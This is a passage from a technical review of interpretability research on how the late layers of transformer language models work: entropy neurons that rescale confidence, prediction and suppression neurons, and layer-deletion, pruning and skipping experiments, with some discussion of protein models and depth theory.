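A layer can shrink every logit by the same factor, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the order of the tokens. The late rises and falls in entropy could all come from changes to individual tokens' logits instead, but those changes can also reorder the tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced the uniform shrinking to a handful of "entropy neurons" in the last layer, the clearest known case of neurons that adjust confidence and little else. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

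### Lengthening the state to shrink the logits

The output head's matrix hardly responds to some directions. In GPT-2 Small it turns a state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions, so their output has little direct effect on the logits, but it does affect the normalisation step before the matrix. This step subtracts the average of the state's coordinates from each of them and divides the result by their standard deviation. (Llama models skip the subtraction, which makes no difference here.) The standard deviation is proportional to the length of the centred vector. A large write into one of these dimensions makes that vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

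Suppose the centred state is 10 units long and the leading token is 3 logits ahead of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 0.95, as in the earlier rescaling example. A neuron now adds a vector 17.3 units long in an ignored direction at right angles to the state. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or 20, so the divisor doubles and the gap falls to 1.5 logits. The leading token stays ahead, but its probability drops to 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.28 to 0.69 bits. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would have had the same effect. The added vector had to be longer than the state, which helps explain why entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large output weights. A neuron can also raise confidence by cancelling what is already in the ignored direction, which shortens the state.

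A common way to estimate a neuron's effect on the logits is to multiply its output weights by the head's matrix. In the example, the result is close to zero, so this method would miss the mechanism. The angle test used by Csordás and colleagues would count the neuron's write as a new feature because it is perpendicular to the stream, even though it only rescales the prediction.

### What happens when the neurons are switched off

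Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found an entropy neuron while looking for neurons with large weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them through training is probably useful. One neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. When Gurnee and colleagues artificially raised its activation, the divisor and the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. A neuron one layer below wrote in nearly the opposite direction and lowered the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to extreme values does not establish what it does on ordinary text.

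Stolfo and colleagues therefore studied ordinary web text. For each neuron they replaced the activation with its average and measured how much the loss on each token changed. This is the total effect. They then repeated the replacement with the divisor frozen at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The part that depends on normalisation is

share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

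Entropy neurons had about 80% of their effect through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the share was close to zero. Most of the entropy neurons' effect in Pythia and Gemma therefore bypasses the normalisation, and that part is not guaranteed to preserve the ranking of the tokens.

How a model is trained may explain some of this variation. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, seems to enlarge the set of directions that the output head ignores. Stolfo and colleagues saw this in two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in their use of dropout.

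In a more drastic test, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They did this one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the models to recover from each change. If entropy neurons work by altering the divisor, they should have no effect in the modified models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one.

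The modified GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was about 12% lower than in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy reached 3.4 percentage points. Baroni and colleagues consider the increase in overconfidence too large to be explained by the lost neurons alone, and suggest that the other components may have worked less well with less uniform inputs. Across the GPT-2 family, the modified models' loss was generally only slightly higher than that of the best unmodified version, so this way of controlling confidence seems useful to GPT-2 but not essential.

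### Hedging on repeated text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small mostly makes the model less confident. When its activation exceeded the average, Stolfo and colleagues cut it back to the average and looked at individual tokens. Without the extra activation, the model did slightly better where its top prediction was right and much worse on some tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but incorrectly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

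Repeated text shows the effect most clearly. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens of web text twice. During the second copy, attention heads known as induction heads let the model predict the next token by finding where the current token appeared earlier and copying what followed it. Entropy drops sharply, but the neuron limits the drop. Holding its activation at its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to another 70%. On natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, the reduction was up to 20%.

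Another entropy neuron in the same layer is active mainly at the start of a repetition, when copying is least reliable. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else. Other neurons in the group slightly lower the entropy on repeated text. Entropy neurons can therefore raise or lower uncertainty, and the strongest of them raises it.

### Moving the output towards token frequencies

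Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust confidence by a different route. When a model has little to go on, a sensible forecast is the frequency of each token in the training text. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, less confident predictions were indeed closer to these frequencies. Token frequency neurons change how close the prediction is by shifting each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

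new z(i) = z(i) + c · log f(i)

Here f(i) is the frequency of token i, and c depends on the neuron's activation and may be negative. Unlike a change in the divisor, this shift can reorder the tokens. Suppose "Paris" leads "the" by 1 logit and "the" is 1,000 times as frequent. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so a shift with c = 0.2 raises "the" by 1.4 relative to "Paris" and puts it ahead by 0.4. Halving all the logits would leave "Paris" ahead by 0.5.

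One such neuron in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain this unexpected direction by noting that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. In the capitals experiment of Lv and colleagues, by contrast, the last MLP pushed towards common tokens. Neither adjustment is a pure rescaling, though both affect confidence.

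### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

Most of the late neurons with a clear effect on the output act on a narrower set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a group of related tokens, such as numbers from 1700 to 2050 that usually denote years, and have little effect on most other tokens. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, such as all tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Prediction neurons become common after the model's middle layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports it in 16 models, with prediction neurons most common about 85% of the way through the layers.

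That paper treats suppression neurons as the main sign of its sharpening stage and suggests that they remove features the model no longer needs. As evidence, it reports that running a block of five layers twice lowers the final entropy when the block is in the second half of the model. The experiment doesn't isolate suppression neurons, because repeating the block also repeats its attention heads, prediction neurons and other components.

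Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. This fits badly with the idea that suppression neurons clear away irrelevant options. They propose that prediction and suppression neurons provide separate, imperfect estimates of whether a year comes next, and that combining these estimates is more reliable than using any one. Suppression could then either sharpen or flatten the prediction. Reducing the probability of a year from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the model more certain about whether one is coming, while reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 makes it less certain.

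Prediction and suppression neurons favour some tokens over others, so they can re-rank candidates. They are also much more common than entropy neurons. In the strongest Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, according to *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Entropy neurons make up at most about 0.2% of a single layer.

### How far the mechanism reaches

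In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of five models for neurons that write mainly into the ignored directions and affect all tokens' logits almost equally. They then tested these neurons on prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". An answer could come from the model's memory, from the false statement, or from neither. The table gives the share of prompts on which the source of the answer changed when they replaced each neuron's activation with its average.

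| Model | Neurons in the last MLP | Entropy neurons per 1,000 | Source of answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Phi-1.5 | 8,192 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 14,336 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 0.7 | 0.5% |

The changes are few, but a pure rescaling would have produced none, since the models always output their top token and only the output head reads the last layer's MLP. So when Phi-1.5 followed the prompt and changed its answer for the official language of Kentucky from "English" to "Japanese", the neurons must have been affecting the order of the candidate tokens. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. If so, they do it through their direct effect on the logits.

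In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons also had smaller output weights than other neurons, although the mechanism seems to require large ones. A neuron with small output weights can't lengthen the state much unless its activation is very large. Some of these neurons may therefore write to the same part of the state as entropy neurons without having the same function. A test with a frozen divisor would settle this, as it did for LLaMA2 7B.

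*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with nearly identical weight statistics. The neurons could still become active on different inputs after fine-tuning.

Stolfo et al. and Tighidet et al. searched only the last layer, in models of up to 7 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence for pure confidence adjustment therefore concerns a few neurons in that layer, and it lends little support to the claim that the whole second half of the model only adjusts confidence.

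### Is uncertainty itself a feature?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may maintain one or more "global uncertainty directions". Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a candidate in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer learned two opposite directions that lie partly in the dimensions the output head ignores. Their combined strength correlated closely with the prediction's entropy. Removing the information along one of them shifted the entropy much more than removing it along random directions, and freezing the divisor greatly reduced the shift.

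The correlation alone does not show that the model represents its uncertainty. Writing along this direction changes the divisor, which changes the entropy, so the size of the write would correlate with entropy even if the direction represented nothing. Sampling temperature correlates with the randomness of the output in the same way.

The repeated-text experiments are better evidence because they trace what drives the neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the main induction head, in the sixth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the activation of the strongest entropy neuron fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. That average carries no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal from the induction heads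 reaches most of the entropy neurons indirectly. The largest direct contributions come from an attention head in the last layer and the MLPs of the three layers before it.

If this is right, several late layers help prepare a signal that a last-layer neuron uses to lower confidence. The neuron probably does not create the feature, because a linear probe with the same input weights could already read whatever the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues similarly describe such neurons as carrying out an action rather than representing a property. Under the composition account, the new feature would have to be in the layers that supply the signal.

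Linear probes trained at every layer to predict the entropy of the final prediction could show where the model's estimate of its uncertainty first appears. If the probes succeed by mid-depth, the late layers only act on an existing estimate, which fits the refinement account. If they succeed only later, and the entropy neurons depend on the feature the probes detect, then late layers add a new feature whose known use is to rescale the prediction. Both accounts would then be partly right about the same layers.

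## Do late layers build on one another's results?

In GPT-2 Small, several late layers help prepare the signal that an entropy neuron in the last layer uses, so some late layers depend on others. If the composition account is right, such dependence should be common, and late layers should compute new features from one another's results. Researchers look for this dependence by removing or reordering layers in a trained network and measuring the effect on the rest of the network. Such experiments on image classifiers led to two interpretations of deep networks that still shape the debate about language models.

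### Many short paths or many small steps

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, started from the way such networks add each layer's write to a running total. With two layers, the final state is

h + g(1)(h) + g(2)(h + g(1)(h))

where g(1) and g(2) are the functions that compute the two writes. Data can pass through each layer or skip it, which gives four paths from input to output. With n layers there are 2^n paths. An older design such as VGG, which has no such additions, has only one path.

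Veit and colleagues found that removing any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy on small images to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, removing most single blocks made no noticeable difference. They explain that a deletion breaks VGG's only path but leaves half of the residual network's paths intact. Removing ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Its error also rose gradually when they shuffled the blocks. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, would also get gradually worse as networks were removed, so they concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks whose paths don't strongly depend on each other.

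Counting paths exaggerates this independence. The four paths through two layers become four separate terms only if g(2) is linear, because only then does g(2)(h + g(1)(h)) split into g(2)(h) + g(2)(g(1)(h)). The exclusive-or layer from the first section does not split this way. It writes 1 when it receives only a or only b, but 0 when it receives both, whereas adding its outputs for a and b separately gives 2. The picture of separate paths therefore fails for layers that compose features.

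Other evidence from image classifiers suggested that extra depth may add little. *On residual network depth* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers found a wide, much shallower residual network could outperform a very deep, thin one.

The second interpretation treats each layer as one step in a gradual improvement. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, approximated the effect of a small write on the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

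loss after the write ≈ loss before it + write · gradient

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's write to the state and the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A negative cosine means the write points toward lower loss, and they found it negative throughout, especially in the higher blocks. In two of their four architectures, the first few blocks also changed the state drastically, by up to twice its length, and removing them severely damaged performance. Most of the higher blocks made small changes, and the networks still worked when any one of them was removed. The researchers concluded that early blocks learn new representations while later ones mostly refine them.

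The negative cosines are weak evidence for that conclusion, since training adjusts every layer to lower the loss. A late layer that computed an exclusive-or and wrote the correct answer would also have a negative cosine. The small size of the later layers' writes is more informative, although small writes can still change the answer. In the 110-layer network, the last five blocks corrected the predictions for many borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability was enough. Jastrzębski and colleagues call this refinement, although it changes which class ranks first.

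They also tried giving several blocks the same weights, which should work if these blocks all perform the same kind of step. Naive sharing made the states grow out of control and led to overfitting, though simple fixes helped. So blocks that refine the same representation may still need to change it in different ways.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* applied similar tests to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, deleting each layer in turn or swapping it with its neighbour. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. The first layer was an exception in every model, because deleting or moving it spread the prediction over a great many tokens. The paper describes this layer as an extension of the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful.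 For the layers in between, swapping two did less damage than deleting one.

The swaps suggest that neighbouring middle layers depend little on each other. Swapping layers 19 and 20 makes layer 20 run without layer 19's result. But layer 25 still receives both results, so the swap cannot show whether layer 25 combines them.

It is less clear how much the deletions count against the composition account. The model kept its top prediction in 72–95% of cases, so the top token changed in the other 5–28%. Deleting a layer that only rescaled the prediction would have changed none. Later layers may also partly compensate for a deleted layer (self-repair), making it seem less important than it normally is. Self-repair is itself a form of dependence, because the later layers have to respond to what an earlier layer did or didn't write.

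The paper proposed its four stages to explain this uneven sensitivity. In the first stage, the model assembles words, and attention concentrates on the few tokens just before the current one. In the second, it builds features. Up to about the middle of the stack, linear probes become more accurate at detecting whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, while the logit lens's predictions remain very uncertain. The paper describes the boundaries as approximate and notes that several stages may occur within one layer and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

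The third stage, in which prediction neurons turn features into candidate tokens, most closely resembles an ensemble. In one experiment, probes used the activations of prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A probe that combined many prediction neurons outperformed a probe on any single one, and sometimes outperformed the model's own top prediction. Several neurons therefore carry partial evidence for the same ending. However, the probe combined that evidence itself, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the neurons' contributions are simply added together in the model or later layers compute something new from them.

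### Pruning the deeper half

Deleting one layer at a time may miss layers that can stand in for each other. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, therefore removed whole blocks of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block whose input and output states were most alike, as measured by

distance = arccos(cosine between the two states) / π

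at the last token. If the state hardly changes across a block, they reasoned, the next layer will receive nearly the same input without it. The most similar states were usually in the deeper layers, except for the very last layer, which changed the state a great deal. After removing a block, they fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair the mismatch, a step they call healing.

Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed roughly flat, then dropped suddenly to chance after removing about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen. Healing changed these limits only modestly. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers are critical for storing knowledge.

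Llama-2 70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers and still choose the right letters, so most of the removed layers were not necessary for the choice. The information about which option is correct was probably available before them, or the remaining layers could supply it. Some of the late re-ordering of answer letters that a lens shows in Pythia-6.9B may therefore be the gradual translation of an earlier result into a letter, although Pythia is a much weaker model and may work differently.

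When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama-2 70B, however, its scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common-sense reasoning, fell with any amount of pruning. The average next-token loss also rose steadily as they removed more layers. They considered that the deeper layers may be needed for reasoning, or for any task where the model has to write many tokens before its answer. To decide between these explanations, they had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, which they took as initial evidence that the deeper layers are needed for reasoning.

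That comparison is not very convincing. Writing out the reasoning lowered the unpruned model's accuracy on MMLU from about 69% to 43%, so these questions do not seem to need it. In a GSM8K solution, one wrong number can make everything after it wrong. If a solution has 100 crucial tokens, a model that gets each one right with probability 0.999 completes it about 90% of the time, but only 37% of the time if that probability falls to 0.99. A small rise in the error rate per token could therefore cause a large drop in math accuracy, even if no late layer performs a step of the reasoning. HellaSwag needs no written solution, so its decline does support the first explanation. But the task is to choose the ending that best fits a text, which is close to what the next-token loss already measures.

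*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even one layer can sharply reduce scores on GSM8K and on a programming benchmark. The layers whose removal caused sharp drops differed between model families and tasks. Some deeper layers in Llama and some early layers in Qwen were nearly dispensable. The drops show that a layer matters for these tasks, but not whether it matters because other layers use its result or because it writes directly towards the output.

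### Smaller writes that mostly strengthen the stream

Csordás and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and on the same ten GSM8K problems as their logit lens experiment. They first divided the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream by the length of the stream before the addition. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

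Some decline in the relative size of each layer's write is inevitable, since the stream grows as layers add to it. Suppose every layer wrote a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After l layers the stream would have length √l, so the next write would be 32% as long as the stream after 10 layers, 16% after 40 and 11% after 80. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay penalizes large weights. This dilution is gradual, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden drop at mid-depth.

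The angle between the writes and the stream changes at the same depth. After the first layers, the cosine is mostly positive for a stretch, then tends to be negative for a longer one, and turns positive again around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues interpret this last change as the point where the model stops erasing features and starts strengthening existing ones.

The earlier example of a write with a cosine of 0.95 could have included a new feature, and with a smaller cosine, far more of the write could be new. The share of a write's squared length that lies along the stream is the square of the cosine, so with a cosine of 0.1, 1% lies along the stream and 99% lies in other directions. Even that 99% may contain nothing new. Suppose the stream contains 100 features at right angles, each with strength 1, so that its length is 10. A layer that raises one of them from 1 to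 2 only strengthens an existing feature, yet its write has a cosine of exactly 0.1. Another layer could have the same cosine but mostly add a new feature, by writing 0.1 units along the stream and 0.995 units in a direction that no layer has used before.

Normalisation makes the positive part of the cosine even less important. Attention, the MLPs and the output head all normalise the stream before reading it. If a layer wrote exactly along the stream, it would turn h into, say, 1.2 · h, which normalises to the same vector as h. The only effect would be to make later writes smaller relative to the longer stream. Any effect a late layer has on the prediction must therefore come mainly from the part of its write orthogonal to the stream. Any new features would be in that part too, which is why the cosine can miss them.

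### Skipping a layer and measuring the later writes

A more direct test is to remove a layer and see whether later layers change what they write. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with one layer skipped, and computed for each later layer l

relative change = length of (write(l) − write′(l)) / length of write(l)

where write′(l) is the write in the second run. If the change is 0, layer l didn't use the missing layer's result, even indirectly. If it is 1, the difference is as long as the original write. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts because a deep computation might need certain layers only occasionally. This choice favours finding dependence, which makes low values more persuasive.

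Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what many later layers added to the residual stream, while skipping one in the second half changed this much less. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output probabilities. Late layers therefore seem to contribute directly to the prediction and rely little on each other.

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen point in the text and measured the effects only after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model, apart from a few at the top, now had almost no effect on what later layers wrote. It also changed the predictions for later tokens much less than skipping a layer in the first half did. They concluded that late layers refine the prediction for the current token rather than compute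 intermediate results for reuse elsewhere in the text.

Part of this contrast arises because attention in each layer reads the states that enter that layer at earlier positions. In an 80-layer model, a result that layer 70 writes at one token can therefore reach later tokens only through layers 71 to 80, while a result from layer 10 can reach them through any of the 70 layers above it. But a layer just above the middle still has almost half the model's layers above it, so a shortage of later layers can't fully explain its weak effect.

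The experiment also keeps the text fixed, so its finding that late layers hardly affect later tokens applies only to their influence inside the network. When a model generates a reply, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. If a late layer makes "Sorry" more likely than "Sure", it affects the rest of the reply, even if no later position directly uses that layer's output.

The results are strong evidence against long chains of computation in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, but they don't rule out new features there. Suppose the state at mid-depth contains four properties, a, b, c and d. Layer 50 computes the exclusive-or of a and b, and layer 60 does the same for c and d. Both write their results in directions that the output head reads. Skipping layer 50 would not change what layer 60 writes, even though each layer has created a new feature from earlier ones. Csordás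 and colleagues did find that late layers depend on early ones, but late layers don't seem to use one another's new results.

A small relative change could also hide an important one. If a late layer normally writes 10 units and skipping another layer alters 1 of them, the relative change is only 0.1, but that unit might contain the one feature that depended on the skipped layer. Checking this would require probing for particular features with and without the skip.

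The pattern held in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. It was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B differed in its lower layers, which hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens. From about layer 40, the model began to combine information across positions, and one layer drew on the results of many layers below it. Independence between neighbouring layers therefore doesn't establish that a model has finished composing features, because a later layer may still combine their results.

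### What two layers produce only together

Kim and Lim approached the question with the exact definition of dependence given earlier, which they obtain by running the same state h through different subsets of layers. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, there are four possible runs:

F(none) = h

F(i) = h + g(i)(h)

F(j) = h + g(j)(h)

F(i, j) = h + g(i)(h) + g(j)(h + g(i)(h))

To find what only the two layers together produce, they start with the joint run and subtract each layer's separate run. This removes the starting state once too often, so they add it back:

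F(i, j) − F(i) − F(j) + F(none) = g(j)(h + g(i)(h)) − g(j)(h)

All other terms cancel. If both layers were linear, the result would be g(j)(g(i)(h)), which Veit and colleagues describe as the contribution of the path through both layers. With nonlinear layers, the result also includes the effects of any interaction between h and g(i)(h) in layer j.

The same method works for larger groups. For three layers, Kim and Lim start with the run that uses all three, subtract the three runs with two layers, add the three runs with one layer, and subtract the starting state. The remainder, which they call the connected component, appears only when all three layers act together. They divide its length by that of the last layer's write. For two neighbouring layers, this is the ratio Csordás and colleagues measured, although Kim and Lim average it and Csordás and colleagues report the maximum.

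This measure rose during training in all 35 combinations of model and group size tested. There were seven models: five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. For pairs of neighbouring layers, the average rose from 0.30–0.43 at the first available checkpoint to 0.52–0.80 at the last. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. (It can exceed 1 because it combines writes from runs with different layers missing.) In Pythia-1.4B, the measure stayed near its starting level until the model had seen about 2.1 billion tokens, so these models appear to learn dependence between layers.

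Kim and Lim then subtracted the connected component from the stream during a run, and compared the effect with subtracting a random vector of equal length at the same place. They measured the damage by perplexity, which doubles with each extra bit of average loss per token. Removing the connected component raised perplexity more in all 35 cases. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors for groups of four layers were 1.1 and 1.04.

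A random vector is a weak baseline because most of it probably lies in directions the model hardly uses, so removing any real part of a layer's write might do more damage. A fairer test would remove an equally long part of the same write that doesn't depend on the earlier layers. The experiment still shows that the joint computation affects the model's predictions, so the layers don't all work independently. It doesn't show whether the joint computation creates features, since a layer that only rescales can also depend on earlier layers.

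For the question about late layers, where this dependence occurs matters more than its average size. The table lists the groups of neighbouring layers where Kim and Lim measured the strongest dependence, and the model's perplexity after they removed each whole group.

| Model | Layers | Most dependent pair | Most dependent four | Perplexity of full model | Without the pair | Without the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
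| Pythia-410M | 24 | 21–22 | 5–8 | 34.7 | 85.5 | 15,978 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 13–14 | 2–5 | 30.4 | 90.6 | 5,536 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 26.1 | 169 | 7,915 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 29–30 | 2–5 | 22.0 | 39.4 | 1,119 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 2–3 | 3–6 | 19.3 | 179 | 8,146 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 13–14 | 1–4 | 24.4 | 146 | 2,866 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 29–30 | 27–30 | 11.0 | 26.7 | 44.9 |

In five of the seven models, the pair of layers with the strongest dependence is near the end of the model. But the most dependent group of four layers is early in every model except Amber-7B. In Pythia-410M, dependence among groups of three to six layers also became concentrated in a band of early layers during training. Computations that need several layers in a row therefore seem to occur mostly in the first half of the model, as expected under the refinement account, though the last few layers often interact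 strongly in pairs.

These late pairs are harder to interpret because their interaction could come from combining features or from adjusting confidence, as the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small do. Removing a late pair does surprisingly little damage in some models. In Pythia-2.8B, perplexity was 39.4 without the most dependent pair and 38.4 without the least dependent one. In OLMo-1B, the corresponding figures were 146 and 49.3, so the late pair seems to matter more there.

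Kim and Lim's results also cast doubt on using similarity to find redundant layers. Pairs of layers with similar states tended to have weaker dependence in all seven models. But in Amber-7B, removing the most similar pair of neighbouring layers raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it only to 26.9. Gromov and colleagues' pruning method treats similar states as a sign that layers are dispensable, which they evidently are not in every model.

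The two studies only partly agree about the late layers. Csordás and colleagues found weak dependence through most of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, even when they took the maximum. Kim and Lim found some of the strongest pairs near the top of smaller and older models, none with more than 7 billion parameters. They also measured only neighbouring layers, so a layer at one quarter of the depth could be essential to one at three quarters without appearing in their results. Applying their method to distant pairs in a recent large model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A weakness of both methods is that skipping layers gives the remaining ones inputs they did not encounter in training.

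### The same pattern in protein models

Late layers might depend only weakly on one another because models are trained to predict the next token. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, tested this on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids. Some predict the next amino acid, as text models predict the next token, while others fill in masked positions or reconstruct sequences by gradually removing noise (diffusion).

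Siji and colleagues adapted the layer-skipping test for models that read a whole sequence at once, because these models have no future tokens. They masked 15% of the sequence, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the effect at masked positions where they had left the layer in place. In nearly all families, skipping a late layer had little effect on subsequent layers at those other positions. In ESM2, a family of masked models, this pattern was visible at 35 million parameters and grew stronger with size. At 15 billion parameters, they could skip many layers in the second half, one at a time, with little effect on later layers.

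So models trained on tasks other than next-token prediction can also show weak dependence among late layers. The transformer architecture the models share, including its additive stream, may be part of the cause. ESM3 and ProGen3 were exceptions. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the contrast between early and late layers did not grow with model size.

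Siji and colleagues interpret the weak late effects as incremental refinement of the prediction. But all the families that don't predict the next amino acid also had a region of weak effects among their early layers, where the final prediction has barely begun to form. Siji and colleagues suggest that these early layers build features at each position that only later layers use across positions. If weak effects in early layers can have this explanation, weak effects in late layers are not enough to show refinement. Late layers have fewer layers above them that could use such features, but the output head can still read whatever they write.

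## Do harder problems or deeper models use the extra layers for new computation?

Layer skipping measures how much late layers depend on one another for a given set of prompts, but a model might use some of its layers for new computation only on harder prompts. If the composition account is right, it should. While a transformer computes one prediction, information moves only upwards through the stack, so a layer can use only results that lower layers have already written. A problem whose steps build on each other should therefore need more layers as the number of steps grows, and a deeper model should be able to solve problems that a shallower one cannot.

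The number of layers does not have to match the number of steps. To work out how the first and last person in a chain of eight family relations are related, a model could add one relation at a time, which takes seven steps. It could also combine neighbouring relations in pairs, giving four results, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, and a chain of 16 relations needs only one more. So even a model that builds its answer from intermediate results may use only slightly more layers for hard problems than for easy ones.

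### What depth makes possible

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only slowly with input length, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. With enough processors working in parallel, these problems take a constant number of steps, however long the input is. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some simple problems lie outside TC0, such as finding whether a path connects two points in a network (graph connectivity) or tracking a state through a long series of updates. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes lower bounds for connectivity in parallel algorithms that also rest on a conjecture.

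Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve both problems if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. For connectivity, their construction works by doubling. Let B(t, i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^t links leads from point i to point j. Then

B(t+1, i, j) is true if, for some point k, B(t, i, k) and B(t, k, j) are both true

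Each round takes two layers, and handling a network of n points takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers in total. A 32-layer model could handle up to 128 points, and an 80-layer model about 2.1 billion. The construction also needs n³ extra blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points, so context length would limit a real model long before depth did.

These are statements about which weights exist. They do not show that training finds such weights, or that a model trained on ordinary text uses its layers this way. Merrill and Sabharwal tested the first of these gaps by training small transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The fitted relation was

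layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8

which gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and 313 for 24. Every doubling of the length took 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their theoretical construction. Adding width was far less effective, since doubling the width of a 6-layer model extended the sequence by only about seven rearrangements. Transformers can thus learn to use extra depth for longer computations when the training task requires it. Most of the text that language models learn from makes no such demand.

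### Depth scores that do not rise with difficulty

Csordás and colleagues looked for the effect in pretrained models. They gave each layer l an importance e(l), based on how much skipping it changed what later layers wrote at later positions in the answer. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

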